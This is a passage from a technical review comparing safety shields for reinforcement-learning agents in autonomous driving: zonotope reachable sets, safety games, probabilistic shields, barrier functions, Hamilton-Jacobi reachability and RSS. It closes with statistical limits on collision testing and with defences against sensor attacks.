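- The adaption penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. With it, the shielded agents even did better than the average unshielded agent. A constant penalty was enough.
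- The naive record worked much worse with projection than with replacement, as action aliasing would lead one to expect.
- Recording the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A random replacement can be far from anything the policy would have chosen, which upsets on-policy learning. The effect was strong with PPO.

The success of random replacement is surprising, because Kochdumper and colleagues favor projection because a large change to an action might prevent the agent from completing its task. Both can be right, since a small correction suits a trained agent, while a random safe action lets an agent in training try more of the safe actions. Projection keeps returning the agent to the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and hardly any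 after a few unsafe proposals in a row. They also needed a fallback, because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution.

The ranking may not carry over to traffic. In both tasks, the agent has to hold a system at a point in the middle of the safe set, so a random safe action is rarely bad. On a motorway, a random safe action could be braking hard on an empty road. The averages also combine algorithms for continuous actions with two that choose from a list, where the nearest safe action may not be defined. The masking method was an early one that could use only a box of allowed actions centred on the full range. Its intervention rate is not comparable with the others because it is a ratio of set sizes instead of a share of corrected steps.

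### Learning from actions the car never took

An agent that ranks a short list of actions can learn from rejected ones in another way. In Zoon's shield, the car carries out the highest-ranked safe action and only that action enters the memory, so the agent learns nothing about the rejected actions ranked above it. Zoon offers two solutions.

One option is to add a made-up step to the agent's memory whenever the shield rejects its first choice. This step gives the rejected action the same reward as a collision, −1, and is marked as the end of the episode. The target for that action is then exactly −1, because no future reward is added. The agent also stores the real step, with the action the car carried out. This resembles the "both" record of Krasowski and colleagues, except that every rejected action gets the same penalty, however close it was to being safe.

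The other solution leaves the rewards alone and adds a term to the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

λ · Σᵢ Oᵢ · exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ).

Here Qᵢ is the estimated value of action i, Oᵢ is 1 if the shield would reject the action and 0 otherwise, and λ and β are settings. The term is large when rejected actions have high values compared with permitted ones.

Suppose the network assigns values of 0.8 to accelerating, 0.6 to holding speed and 0.5 to braking, and the shield would allow only braking. With β = 5, the softmax probabilities of the two rejected actions sum to 0.86. If training lowers both of their values to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.31 and braking has the highest value. During training, the shield must check every action to compute this sum, whereas it normally stops at the first safe one.

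Zoon reports that both techniques taught the agent to avoid proposing unsafe actions in the CARLA simulator, on a straight road with a single lane of traffic. Both also teach the agent any mistakes the shield makes. If the shield rejects a safe manoeuvre because its reachable sets are too large, the agent learns to rank that manoeuvre low. Engineers who later tighten the sets would probably have to retrain the agent before it used the manoeuvres that the shield no longer rejects.

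### Fewer emergency stops

Corrections also affect passengers, since the last resort is usually hard braking. A fixed penalty for each intervention is difficult to tune. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) shows this with a simulated robot that has to reach buttons among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened, while with a penalty of 0.1 the agent prioritized avoiding the shield over its task and performed far worse.

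They reduce interventions by checking further ahead. One action of the agent lasts several time steps, but before each step their shield verifies only that step and a fail-safe manoeuvre after it. An action can therefore pass at first and end in an emergency stop halfway through. To prevent this, the program checks the whole action plus a stop before the robot moves. If that check fails, proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes, while proactive projection shortens the planned movement to the longest stretch that looks free of obstacles. If neither method finds an action, the robot takes a neutral one, such as not moving. The step-by-step shield stays on throughout, so safety does not depend on the earlier check.

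In the simulated obstacle courses, proactive projection greatly reduced emergency stops and lowered reward only slightly. Random replacement helped less because it often found no action that passed the safety check. For a robot arm working next to a person, both methods cut interventions to about a tenth, with little or no loss of performance.

Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, which automatically adjusts the weight of the penalty to keep interventions below a limit. The method failed to learn a good policy for the robot arm, even after extensive tuning. None of these tests involved a car, and the intervention count covers only emergency stops. An action that the program changes in advance is also a correction, so developers must still decide which corrections to record.

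### Whether a shield limits the best possible driving

Besides affecting how well an agent learns, a shield might prevent it from ever reaching the best safe driving policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield leaves that policy within reach.

A perfect shield keeps the car within the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and it changes an action only if that action could take the car out of this set. Such a shield makes any policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. Shielded policies can therefore achieve exactly the same rewards as safe policies, so the best shielded reward equals the best safe reward. An agent within ε of the best shielded reward is also within ε of the best safe reward.

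The result also requires every training episode to start in the safe set. The rewards must be bounded, and both the rewards and the way the car responds to its actions must stay the same over time. The same shield must stay on after training, and its output must depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A shield that falls back on a stored manoeuvre meets this last condition only if the manoeuvre counts as part of the state, because otherwise the same proposal in the same traffic can lead to different actions.

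Zonotope shields are not perfect in this sense, because they reject some safe actions. If a shield always rejects a safe lane change, the best shielded policy keeps the car behind the lorry, however long the agent trains. The theorem then guarantees less, but it still shows that the loss comes from the shield's conservatism rather than from intervention itself.

It also guarantees convergence only for algorithms that would converge without the shield. Deep actor-critic methods generally have no convergence proof, so the stalled TD3 runs that Markgraf and colleagues found do not contradict this guarantee.

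Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They trained it with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, using five random seeds. With a shield that simulated each action followed by a stop, the car had no safety violations during training. Its final reward was at least as high as an unshielded agent's when that agent's episodes ended at every violation. It also learned the circle task much faster, because the shield prevented the many attempts that would have ended at the wall. A shield that relied only on a neural network's estimate of safety let some violations through. Both shields were learned approximations, so the experiment shows that an imperfect shield can be permissive enough on simple tasks with stationary obstacles.

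### Adding the shield later, or taking it away

An engineer can also train the agent without the shield, so that each simulated step takes much less computation, and add the shield for deployment. The deployed car is just as safe, because the shield still checks every action, but the agent has not learned to drive with the shield's interventions. On the motorway, it might speed up behind the lorry to enter a gap that the shield will not let it enter. The shield slows the car, the agent speeds up again, and the cycle repeats. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work that reports such behaviour, known as chattering. An agent trained with the shield can learn to hang back and wait for a larger gap.

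Driving studies do not clearly favour either training with the shield or adding it afterwards. When Kochdumper and colleagues added their shield to a trained agent, the agent reached its goal slightly more often than it had without the shield. In the lane-changing study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, agents that received the mask only after training reached the goal about as often as the better of the two networks trained with it. Agents that explore without a shield encounter more of the traffic's behaviour, including what happens after a mistake, but they can do so only in a simulator because a real car needs the shield from the first action.

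Removing the shield after training is much riskier. The masked agents in the lane-changing study depended on the mask and often collided without it. Penalties and Zoon's techniques reduce the number of unsafe proposals but do not guarantee that none remain. The optimality theorem does not rule them out either. A policy that is optimal with the shield may propose moving left at either 1 m/s or 0.2 m/s, because the shield turns both into the same drift and they earn the same reward. Without the shield, a proposal of 1 m/s moves the car into the path of the faster car.

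## How other kinds of shield compare

None of these training methods depends on zonotopes. A shield only has to determine whether an action is safe, and it can do that in several other ways. A simple case shows how these ways differ.

A car drives at 20 m/s, 23 m behind a lorry doing 15 m/s. The agent proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and will choose again in 0.5 s. Both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s², and the lorry may do so at any moment. From these speeds, the car needs 25 m to stop and the lorry 14.1 m, so a gap of 10.9 m is just enough if both brake at the same instant. Measurements in the calculations below are exact unless an error is given.

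### Solving a game in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues model the car and the traffic as two players who move between a finite number of states. To build a shield, a program first marks every collision as dangerous. It then adds each state from which, whatever the car does, some move by the traffic leads to a dangerous state, and repeats this until no more can be added. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, the car has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the traffic does, and the shield allows exactly those actions. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves.

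Suppose the lorry's speed is constant, the grid stores the gap in steps of 5 m, and the closing speed is 0, 5 or 10 m/s. In each one-second step, the car can lower the closing speed by 5 m/s, hold it or raise it, and the change takes effect at the end of the step. Gaps of 5 and 10 m at 10 m/s are dangerous because the car hits the lorry within one step, as is a gap of 5 m at 5 m/s. The next round adds a gap of 15 m at 10 m/s, since one step later the gap is 5 m and the car is still closing at 5 m/s or more. Another round adds nothing, so a car closing at 10 m/s needs a gap of 20 m. It would need just over 10 m if it could start braking at once, and the coarse grid accounts for the difference.

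If the lorry can brake too, the grid has to store both vehicles' speeds as well as the gap, because with only the gap and the closing speed, the modelled lorry could go on braking forever. With gaps from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, in steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, there are about 97,000 states. Another vehicle with its own gap and speed raises this to 304 million, and one more to about 950 billion. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states.

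The guarantee has no time limit, and on the road the shield only has to look up the current state. But the guarantee holds for the real car only if the model includes every state the car could move to from any point in a grid cell.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend these games to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Their states contain only positions. With a time step of Δ, the acceleration is

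(s(t) − 2s(t−1) + s(t−2))/Δ²,

so a limit on it involves three positions in a row, and a limit on jerk involves four. They prove that the shield has to remember only the last k positions to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, and that in some games it cannot manage with fewer.

Limiting jerk lengthens the stopping distance. If the deceleration can grow by only 16 m/s² each second, it takes half a second to reach 8 m/s², and the car in the example needs 29.9 m to stop instead of 25 m.

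The time to build such a shield can grow as |S|^(k+1)·|A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. Cano and colleagues reduce it by solving for position first, then speed, then acceleration, and discarding any sequence that has already failed. In their test, a car approaches a wall on a flat grid. For 471 by 121 positions, their method took 19 s on a laptop, compared with 48 s for solving everything at once. With a somewhat longer grid and a faster car, every method exceeded the 60 s limit. The obstacles stood still, so the times for traffic would be longer.

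### Accepting a small risk

A game-based shield gives equal weight to a lorry that brakes for no reason and one that brakes at a red light. A probabilistic shield instead takes into account how likely each move is. Könighofer and colleagues define an action as safe if, once it is taken, the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε. The horizon h has to be finite because an event with a fixed, nonzero chance at each step will eventually happen.

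This definition lets the agent take the same small risk again and again. Suppose following too closely for one second carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a crash. A shield with ε = 0.1 per cent allows the car to do this every second, because it could always drop back to a safe distance afterwards. After an hour, the probability of a crash is 97 per cent. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which could be solved by counting the risks already taken, but they describe the existing methods for doing so as conservative and hard to compute.

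In one test, a simulated drone delivered parcels between buildings in gusty wind, with its risk over 20 steps limited to zero, 3 or 5 per cent. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with a limit of 3 or 5 per cent than with a limit of zero or no shield. With a limit of zero, it had to fly a long way round.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget for the whole task. A crash uses up a budget of 1, and the expected budget after each action must not exceed the current one. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, the car could follow too closely for one second. Its remaining budget would then be zero, so it would have to drop back and stay back.

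Their shield also works when the probabilities are unknown. It estimates a range for each one and assumes the worst value in it. If a lorry has not braked hard in 1,000 observations, the simple estimate of the probability of hard braking is zero, while the 95 per cent range runs from 0 to 0.37 per cent. If the model contains a million such probabilities and all the ranges must be right at once with 95 per cent confidence, the upper end of this range rises to 1.7 per cent.

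In tests on three small simulated tasks, none of which involved driving, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it, but with few samples they reduced the agent's reward, and sometimes no shield could be built. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm that a risk is small. The method needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state.

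Other researchers try to build shields without a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) learns to estimate future safety costs and mixes the agent's choice with the action that looks safest, so that the expected cost stays within a budget. In the paper's example, the best permitted policy takes the costly action half the time. The guarantee therefore covers only the average over many runs, and it holds only to within the error of the learned estimate.

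In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use recorded data to find a set of states in which the system can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the unknown transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features. Their theorem applies to a set fixed beforehand, and they note that it does not by itself certify a shield that keeps enlarging its set with the same data during training.

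### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero on their boundary. A filter based on one allows only actions for which

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive setting. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

For the car behind the lorry, a suitable function is the gap g minus the distance the car needs:

h = g − (v² − v_L²)/(2b),

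where v is the car's speed, v_L the lorry's and b the braking limit of 8 m/s². If the lorry brakes as hard as it can, ḣ = −v(1 + u/b) for an acceleration u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With a gap of 23 m, h is 12.1 m. If γ = 1 per second, the car must brake at 3.2 m/s² or more, but if γ = 2, it may still accelerate at 1.65 m/s². A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier and more gently. With several inputs, the filter finds the nearest action that meets the condition by solving a small optimisation problem.

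The guarantee has no time limit as long as some available action always meets the condition, and here full braking always does. The difficulty is finding h. The gap itself cannot serve as h because its rate of change, v_L − v, does not contain the car's acceleration, so the condition cannot determine how hard the car should brake. Cano and colleagues point to high-order barrier functions, which deal with this by including further derivatives.

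Kochdumper and colleagues point out that a suitable barrier function is hard to find when obstacles move. Advocates of barrier functions could answer that the stopping distance provides one for car following. That answer is weaker for a lane change, where the lorry, the faster car and the edge of the road each impose a condition. The car may be able to meet any one of these conditions but not all three. The barrier condition also assumes that the car adjusts its acceleration continuously, so a computer that updates it at intervals needs an extra margin.

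### Keeping a way back to safety

A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} and minimises

|u₀ − a|

where a is the agent's proposal. Every predicted state must be safe, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller is known to keep the system safe for good. For a car, this could be standing still with space in front. The car carries out u₀ and plans again. If the solver fails, the rest of the previous plan is still available.

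Model predictive shielding avoids the optimisation by simulating the agent's action followed by a fixed backup policy. If the simulated trajectory safely reaches the terminal set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

In the example, accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braking fully requires a gap of 23.75 m, which is 75 cm more than is available. Model predictive shielding would therefore brake at 8 m/s², whereas the predictive filter would only reduce the acceleration to 1.47 m/s².

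Both methods use the same induction as a zonotope shield with a fail-safe manoeuvre, but in their basic form they predict a single path instead of a set, so their guarantee depends on an exact model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces this model with a Gaussian process, which is learned from data and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The method predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the backup policy. The shield allows an action if all the ellipsoids are safe and the last one lies in an invariant set, which the backup policy never leaves. The method needs the backup policy and this set in advance, and the paper uses zonotopes to compute the set.

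They allow a failure probability of 0.00001 per step in most tests and add up these probabilities over the whole task. At ten decisions a second, the sum for an hour of driving would be 36 per cent. They also suggest a per-step limit that shrinks over time so that the sum stays small forever. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the ellipsoids would have to reach about seven standard deviations after an hour. At that distance, the guarantee depends on the prediction error being normally distributed even in its extreme tails.

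Another problem is that the ellipsoids are sized with the formula for a single dimension. In two dimensions, an ellipsoid sized for a failure probability of 0.00001 fails to contain the true state about eleven times as often as intended. This doesn't affect a check against one straight boundary.

A simpler approach would be to simulate many random drives, but with 99 per cent confidence the formula Goodall and Belardinelli cite calls for about 460,000 of them per check. (The paper prints 46,000, which is the figure for a failure probability ten times as high.)

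At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield was safe in all ten simulated tasks. Two versions of model predictive shielding were also safe, though they had exact models and no noise. On two simple road tasks with a speed limit, the rewards of all three were within 2 per cent of each other. Early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield allowed some violations. On a hopping robot, it intervened at every step, and the robot earned only the reward for staying upright. They conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the quality of the backup policy and the size of the invariant set.

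Interventions can also leave a car safe but stuck, for example behind the lorry. The method in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) checks whether the agent's policy would remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it simulates the coming steps with the shield on, updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values and picks the action with the highest updated value. Behind the lorry, the agent could then change lane early instead of braking repeatedly.

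The safety guarantee comes from a fallback controller that must already exist, so the prediction improves only performance. The method needs a finite number of states, and the argument that it finds the best safe action applies only to static surroundings. Jin and colleagues tested it in grid worlds, where even short predictions could be enough to find the best path.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

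Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from collisions, like a safety game, but uses the equations of motion. It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that will occur if the car acts as well as possible and the traffic as badly as possible. On a grid, a program starts with V₀ = l, where l is the current margin, such as the gap, and repeats

V_{k+1}(x) = min{l(x), max_u min_d V_k(x′)}.

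Here u is the car's action, d is the disturbance or the traffic's move, and x′ is the state one short time step later. States with a positive value are safe for the time computed so far. If the values stop changing, the guarantee has no time limit.

In the example, the value changes sign at a gap of 10.9 m. A shield that can react instantly would therefore let the car accelerate at a gap of 23 m and brake fully when it reaches this boundary. The barrier function h is also zero here, so the two methods classify the same states as safe and differ only in how early they act. No correct shield could allow more states, because beyond the boundary the lorry can force a collision.

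The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each variable, a grid over the gap and two speeds has a million points. Modelling tyre slip adds sideways position, heading, sideways speed and turning rate, for a total of seven variables. The grid then has 10¹⁴ points and would fill 800 terabytes at eight bytes each.

Learning the value function from data avoids computing it on a grid. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, do this for a car that has to swerve on a slippery road. One part of their safety function measures the overlap between the car and the obstacle, and the other measures whether the car is about to skid. They combine the two with a smooth version of the maximum, which is never smaller than the true maximum, so it errs towards safety. A neural network then learns the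 value function from recordings of extreme driving with a real car.

The paper describes its safe set as the complement of the set of unsafe states, but the two printed definitions do not match. The complement contains the states where each disturbance has some steering response that works. The printed safe set is stricter, because it requires a single steering response that works against every disturbance. A real driver's situation is between the two, since the driver can react to a skid as it develops but does not know it in advance.

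The learned value is used only in training, as a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. Nothing checks the finished policy's actions while it drives, so the method is not a shield. Jiang and colleagues report that their agent reached its goal more often, drove more smoothly and kept larger safety margins than the comparison methods, both in simulation and on a real vehicle. These results support using the value as a training signal, but they don't guarantee that any particular swerve is safe.

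Agents trained with safety costs can be less safe than shielded ones. On the simpler of Goodall and Belardinelli's two road tasks, two such agents finished training with safety probabilities of 0.97 and 0, while all the shielded agents had a probability of 1.

### Distance rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns ideas about careful driving into formulas. For a car behind another vehicle, the minimum gap is

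vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_L²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than b_max.

With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and both braking limits at 8 m/s², the minimum is 23.75 m. A 23 m gap is therefore too small, and the car has to start braking within half a second. If the car's guaranteed braking is only 6 m/s², the minimum rises to 32.9 m. Because the result depends so strongly on these settings, two cars that both follow RSS could drive very differently.

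A similar formula covers sideways distances, and other rules cover right of way and places the car cannot see. Together, they are meant to provide something close to the legal safety of Koschi and Althoff.

The main arguments for RSS are that a computer can evaluate its formula almost instantly for every nearby vehicle and that a regulator can read it. But the formula does not describe how the car actually moves, so it accounts for tyre slip, wind and errors in following a plan only if engineers allow for them in the settings. A zonotope shield calculates their effect on a particular manoeuvre. This matters more when the car swerves than when it brakes in a straight line.

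### One proposal, six answers

The next table shows what each method would do with the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² at a gap of 23 m. It omits safety games and probabilistic shields because their results depend on the chosen grid and probabilities.

| Method | Acceleration after the check |
|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | 2 m/s² |
| Barrier function, γ = 2 | 1.65 m/s² |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | −3.2 m/s² |
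| Predictive safety filter | 1.47 m/s² |
| Model predictive shielding | −8 m/s² |
| RSS | −8 m/s² within 0.5 s |
| Zonotope projection with error margins | −0.3 m/s² |

The zonotope result allows for an error of 0.5 m/s in the car's speed and an unplanned acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. Without these margins, it would match the predictive filter's result. The gap between 1.47 and −0.3 therefore comes from allowing for errors, and the other methods' results would change by a similar amount if they did the same. The methods at the top also assume that the car can react at any moment, whereas the zonotope shield keeps each action fixed for half a second.

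### Where zonotopes lose

A grid can store a safe region of any shape, but an ordinary zonotope is convex, so one that contains the paths to the left and right of a lorry also contains the lorry. Slicing helps because the set for one action is much smaller than the set for all actions, and polynomial zonotopes can be non-convex. But non-convex sets are harder to check for overlap, and if the safe region is in two pieces, the shield must still use integer variables, split the set or discard one piece.

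Zonotopes also do worse over long periods. With the errors in the last table, the car's position is uncertain by 0.6 m in each direction after one second, 5 m after five and 15 m after ten, even before any over-approximation. Games and Hamilton-Jacobi methods avoid this build-up because they let the car react to each disturbance as it happens. A feedback controller can also keep the reachable set small, and the shield starts again from a new measurement several times a second. These measures work for braking and short swerves, but less well for a manoeuvre that must be shown to be safe for the next ten seconds before it begins.

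A winning region or a valid barrier function guarantees safety indefinitely. To match this, a zonotope shield must end every plan with a verified stop, so it rejects manoeuvres that are safe only if the car keeps moving, such as merging into fast traffic where stopping would be dangerous.

A zonotope shield only has to account for the vehicles currently around the car. A shield computed from a game or a Hamilton-Jacobi grid has to cover every arrangement of vehicles in advance, and each vehicle adds variables to that computation. For each extra vehicle, the zonotope shield needs only one more predicted set and one more overlap check, which is probably the strongest argument for using it on a busy road.

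### What rests on experiments

Very little of this comparison comes from direct tests. The experiments with RTS and SAILR compare shields that use reachable sets with one that estimates risk, and some of those results have unexplained errors. The quadrotor comparison of replacement, projection and masking gave all three the same safe set, so it cannot show which way of computing the set is best. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with model predictive shielding, but only on simple tasks.

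None of these studies tests a zonotope shield against a barrier function, a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, a safety game or RSS on the same driving task, so those comparisons rest on the mathematics of each method. The mathematics is a reliable guide to how grids grow as state variables are added and how long a guarantee lasts. It is a much weaker guide to how conservative each method is in traffic, which depends on the settings. A fair test would give every method the same car, the same limits on other drivers and the same measurement errors, and then count how many safe actions each one rejects.

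In the table below, the computing times for zonotopes and safety games come from measurements. The other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Disturbances | Moving obstacles | State variables | Horizon | Conservatism | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope reachable sets | Bounded, part of the set | One predicted set each | Six in a car model with tyre slip | Length of the plan, or unlimited with a safe stop | Grows with time and nonlinearity | About 0.04 to 0.14 s per plan in car tests |
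| Safety game | Moves by the opponent | Extra variables for each | Few | Unlimited | Worst case plus grid error | Seconds to over a minute in advance, then a lookup |
| Probabilistic shield | Probabilities | Extra variables for each | Few | Usually a fixed number of steps | Set by the accepted risk | Mostly in advance |
| Control barrier function | Worst case in the condition | Extra conditions for each | Many, if a function is known | Unlimited while the condition can be met | Depends on h and γ | Small optimisation at each step |
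| Predictive filter or shielding | Need added margins | Need predictions | Many | Unlimited with a terminal set | Depends on the terminal set and any backup policy | Optimisation or simulation at each step |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | Moves by the opponent | Extra variables for each | Few | Chosen time, or unlimited if the values settle | Worst case plus grid error | Heavy in advance, then a lookup |
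| RSS | Only through the settings | One check each | Distances and speeds | Unlimited if everyone follows the rules | Depends on the settings | Negligible |

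## Testing the safety claim

Developers usually report that their shield had no collisions, whatever method it uses. That result can rest on a proof, tests or both, and a reviewer has to judge the two separately. A proof covers every situation in which its assumptions hold, including situations that were never tested, while tests can expose a bug or a false assumption.

### What a simulation can confirm

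If a simulator keeps all disturbances and drivers within the assumed limits, a correct theorem already rules out collisions for as long as its guarantee lasts. A collision in such a test would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the code, but the test cannot show whether the limits hold on a real road.

The drives in Kochdumper and colleagues' traffic test lasted longer than the 0.8 s that the shield verified at a time, so their theorem does not cover a whole drive. The collision count is therefore separate evidence about safety and needs statistical analysis.

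A test is more informative about a shield if the shield has to act. In the traffic test, the agent without the shield avoided collisions in 1,990 of the 2,000 scenarios, so the shield had few collisions to prevent. The same paper describes a harder test, in which a simulated drone has to follow a path that runs partly through a forbidden region. An agent trained with a penalty for entering the region needed 2 million training steps instead of 400,000 and still entered it, while two agents that flew with the shield stayed out.

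### How much zero collisions can prove

Suppose each episode ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no collision in n episodes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value for which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The limit is about 0.6 per cent for Raeesi and colleagues' 500 motorway episodes and about 0.15 per cent for the 2,000 traffic scenarios.

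A motorway episode was 500 m long, so 0.6 per cent would mean a collision every 83 km, or every 17 km if the episodes were only as long as the 100 m test track the paper also mentions. To show with the same confidence that a car collides less than once in a million kilometres, engineers would have to drive it three million kilometres without a collision.

Kochdumper and colleagues ran the same 2,000 scenarios with and without their shield, which allows a paired comparison. The agent collided in 10 scenarios without the shield and in none with it. If the shield made no difference, each of those 10 collisions would have been equally likely to happen with or without it. The probability that all 10 would happen in the same condition is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation.

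Despite the small p-value, the result is compatible with a shield that misses a quarter of such collisions. A shield that prevents a share s of them would prevent all 10 with probability s¹⁰, which is 5 per cent when s is 74 per cent.

All these figures apply only to traffic like that in the test. The other vehicles on the simulated motorway never braked or changed direction, so more episodes of this kind would not show what happens when one does. Recorded traffic can also be an easy test. Paparusso and colleagues built their own simulator because the road users in their traffic data mostly followed predefined paths and interacted little. They made the surrounding agents avoid the robot only weakly, so that a bad plan could lead to a crash.

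Scenarios from the same recording share a road, weather and some drivers, so they are not fully independent. If 2,000 scenarios contained only as much information as 200 independent ones, the limit would be 1.5 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

### Seven failures to look for

| Failure | Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bounds too small | Measured states leave the predicted set | Compare measurements with earlier predictions | Widen the bounds |
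| Changed road friction | The car slows less than planned | Run the fail-safe manoeuvre on wet and icy surfaces | Assume less grip and drive more slowly |
| Missed, late or falsified detections | An object appears where the sensors had reported free space | Delete, delay and falsify detections in simulation | Combine independent sensors and enlarge the predicted sets |
| Road users who break the assumed rules | A vehicle leaves its predicted space | Count violations in recorded traffic and simulate more | Relax the limits and keep more distance |
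| Late computation | No new plan is ready in time | Record the longest times on the car's own computer | Plan from a predicted state and store a safe stop |
| Software and rounding errors | A simulated car leaves its set although all inputs are within bounds | Simulate random and extreme inputs | Check the final action again with separate code |
| Excess conservatism | The car stops needlessly | Simulate the actions that the shield rejected | Tighten the sets or measure the bounds better |

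### Disturbances and grip

Engineers fit the disturbance bounds by conformance checking before the drive, and the car can repeat the check on the road. But a short check can miss a violation. Suppose the shield allows for a disturbance of 0.2 m/s² and a speed error of 0.5 m/s. The car is meant to hold its speed, but a 4 per cent downhill slope accelerates it at 0.4 m/s².

If the measurements happen to be exact, the measured speed has risen by 0.4t m/s after t seconds. The check accepts a difference of up to 1 + 0.2t m/s, because the first and last measurements could each be wrong by 0.5 m/s. The violation becomes visible only after 5 s. By then, a shield that looks 2 s ahead could have underestimated the car's furthest position by 40 cm several times. The car should therefore keep old predictions and compare them with measurements over longer periods.

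Reduced friction is even harder to notice, because gentle driving uses little of the available grip. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s needed 35 m to stop. If a slippery road halves its braking, the car is still travelling at 14 m/s after 35 m. To stop in that distance, it would have to start braking from less than 15 m/s.

In this case, the shield has to assume less grip as soon as rain or cold makes it likely, because waiting for the wheels to slip is too late. Neither Kochdumper and colleagues nor Raeesi and colleagues report a test with changed friction.

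### Errors and attacks on the sensors

The shield can handle a late detection if the measurement's age is known. It starts the prediction at the time of the measurement instead of the current time. For a vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, the circle of possible positions one second from now has a radius of 4 m if the measurement is new and 6.8 m if it is 0.3 s old.

A missed object is more serious, because enlarging the sets around detected objects does not help. Engineers can find some misses in the recordings. A new object should first appear either at the edge of the sensors' range or from behind something. If it appears in the middle of space the sensors had reported as free, they probably missed it earlier.

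Standard accuracy figures are not enough to judge this risk. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search that combines heuristics with random changes to find perception errors that make a simulated driving system fail. The search does not need access to the system's internal calculations. It found errors that looked harmless on common perception metrics but still caused failures. A shield needs a limit on the largest error, not just a low average.

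An attacker can also falsify sensor measurements. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how the resulting errors pass from perception and localisation to planning and control, and under what conditions they affect the car's movement. It identifies 12 previously overlooked kinds of attack that exploit the connections between these components, and confirms several in proof-of-concept experiments. A shield depends on the same connections. For example, if an attack shifts the car's estimated position by 1 m, the whole reachable set also shifts by 1 m.

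*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses a safety analysis to identify dangerous scenarios, then simulates them with attacks on radar, cameras and lidar. It measures how the system's safety changes as the attack and sensor settings vary. Engineers could test a shield in the same kind of simulation.

One possible defence against sensor attacks uses constrained zonotopes. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) uses them to compute a set that contains the true state even if an attacker controls all sensors but one.

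1. It predicts the next set of states from the previous one.
2. For each sensor, it keeps only the predicted states that fit that sensor's measurement.
3. It intersects these sets within every group of sensors of a chosen size.
4. It discards the empty intersections and takes the union of the rest.

The group size is small enough that at least one group contains only untouched sensors. The true state is in that group's intersection, so it is also in the union.

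Suppose a car's predicted position is between 18.4 and 21.6 m, and each of three sensors is accurate to within 0.5 m. Two sensors report 20.0 and 20.3 m. If an attacker changes the third report to 25 m, its range does not overlap the prediction, so the method discards it. If the attacker chooses 21.2 m instead, the ranges overlap and the method must keep the report. With groups of one sensor, the resulting set runs from 19.5 to 21.6 m, whereas combining the two untouched sensors would have given 19.8 to 20.5 m. The attacker can therefore make the shield more cautious but cannot push the true position out of the set.

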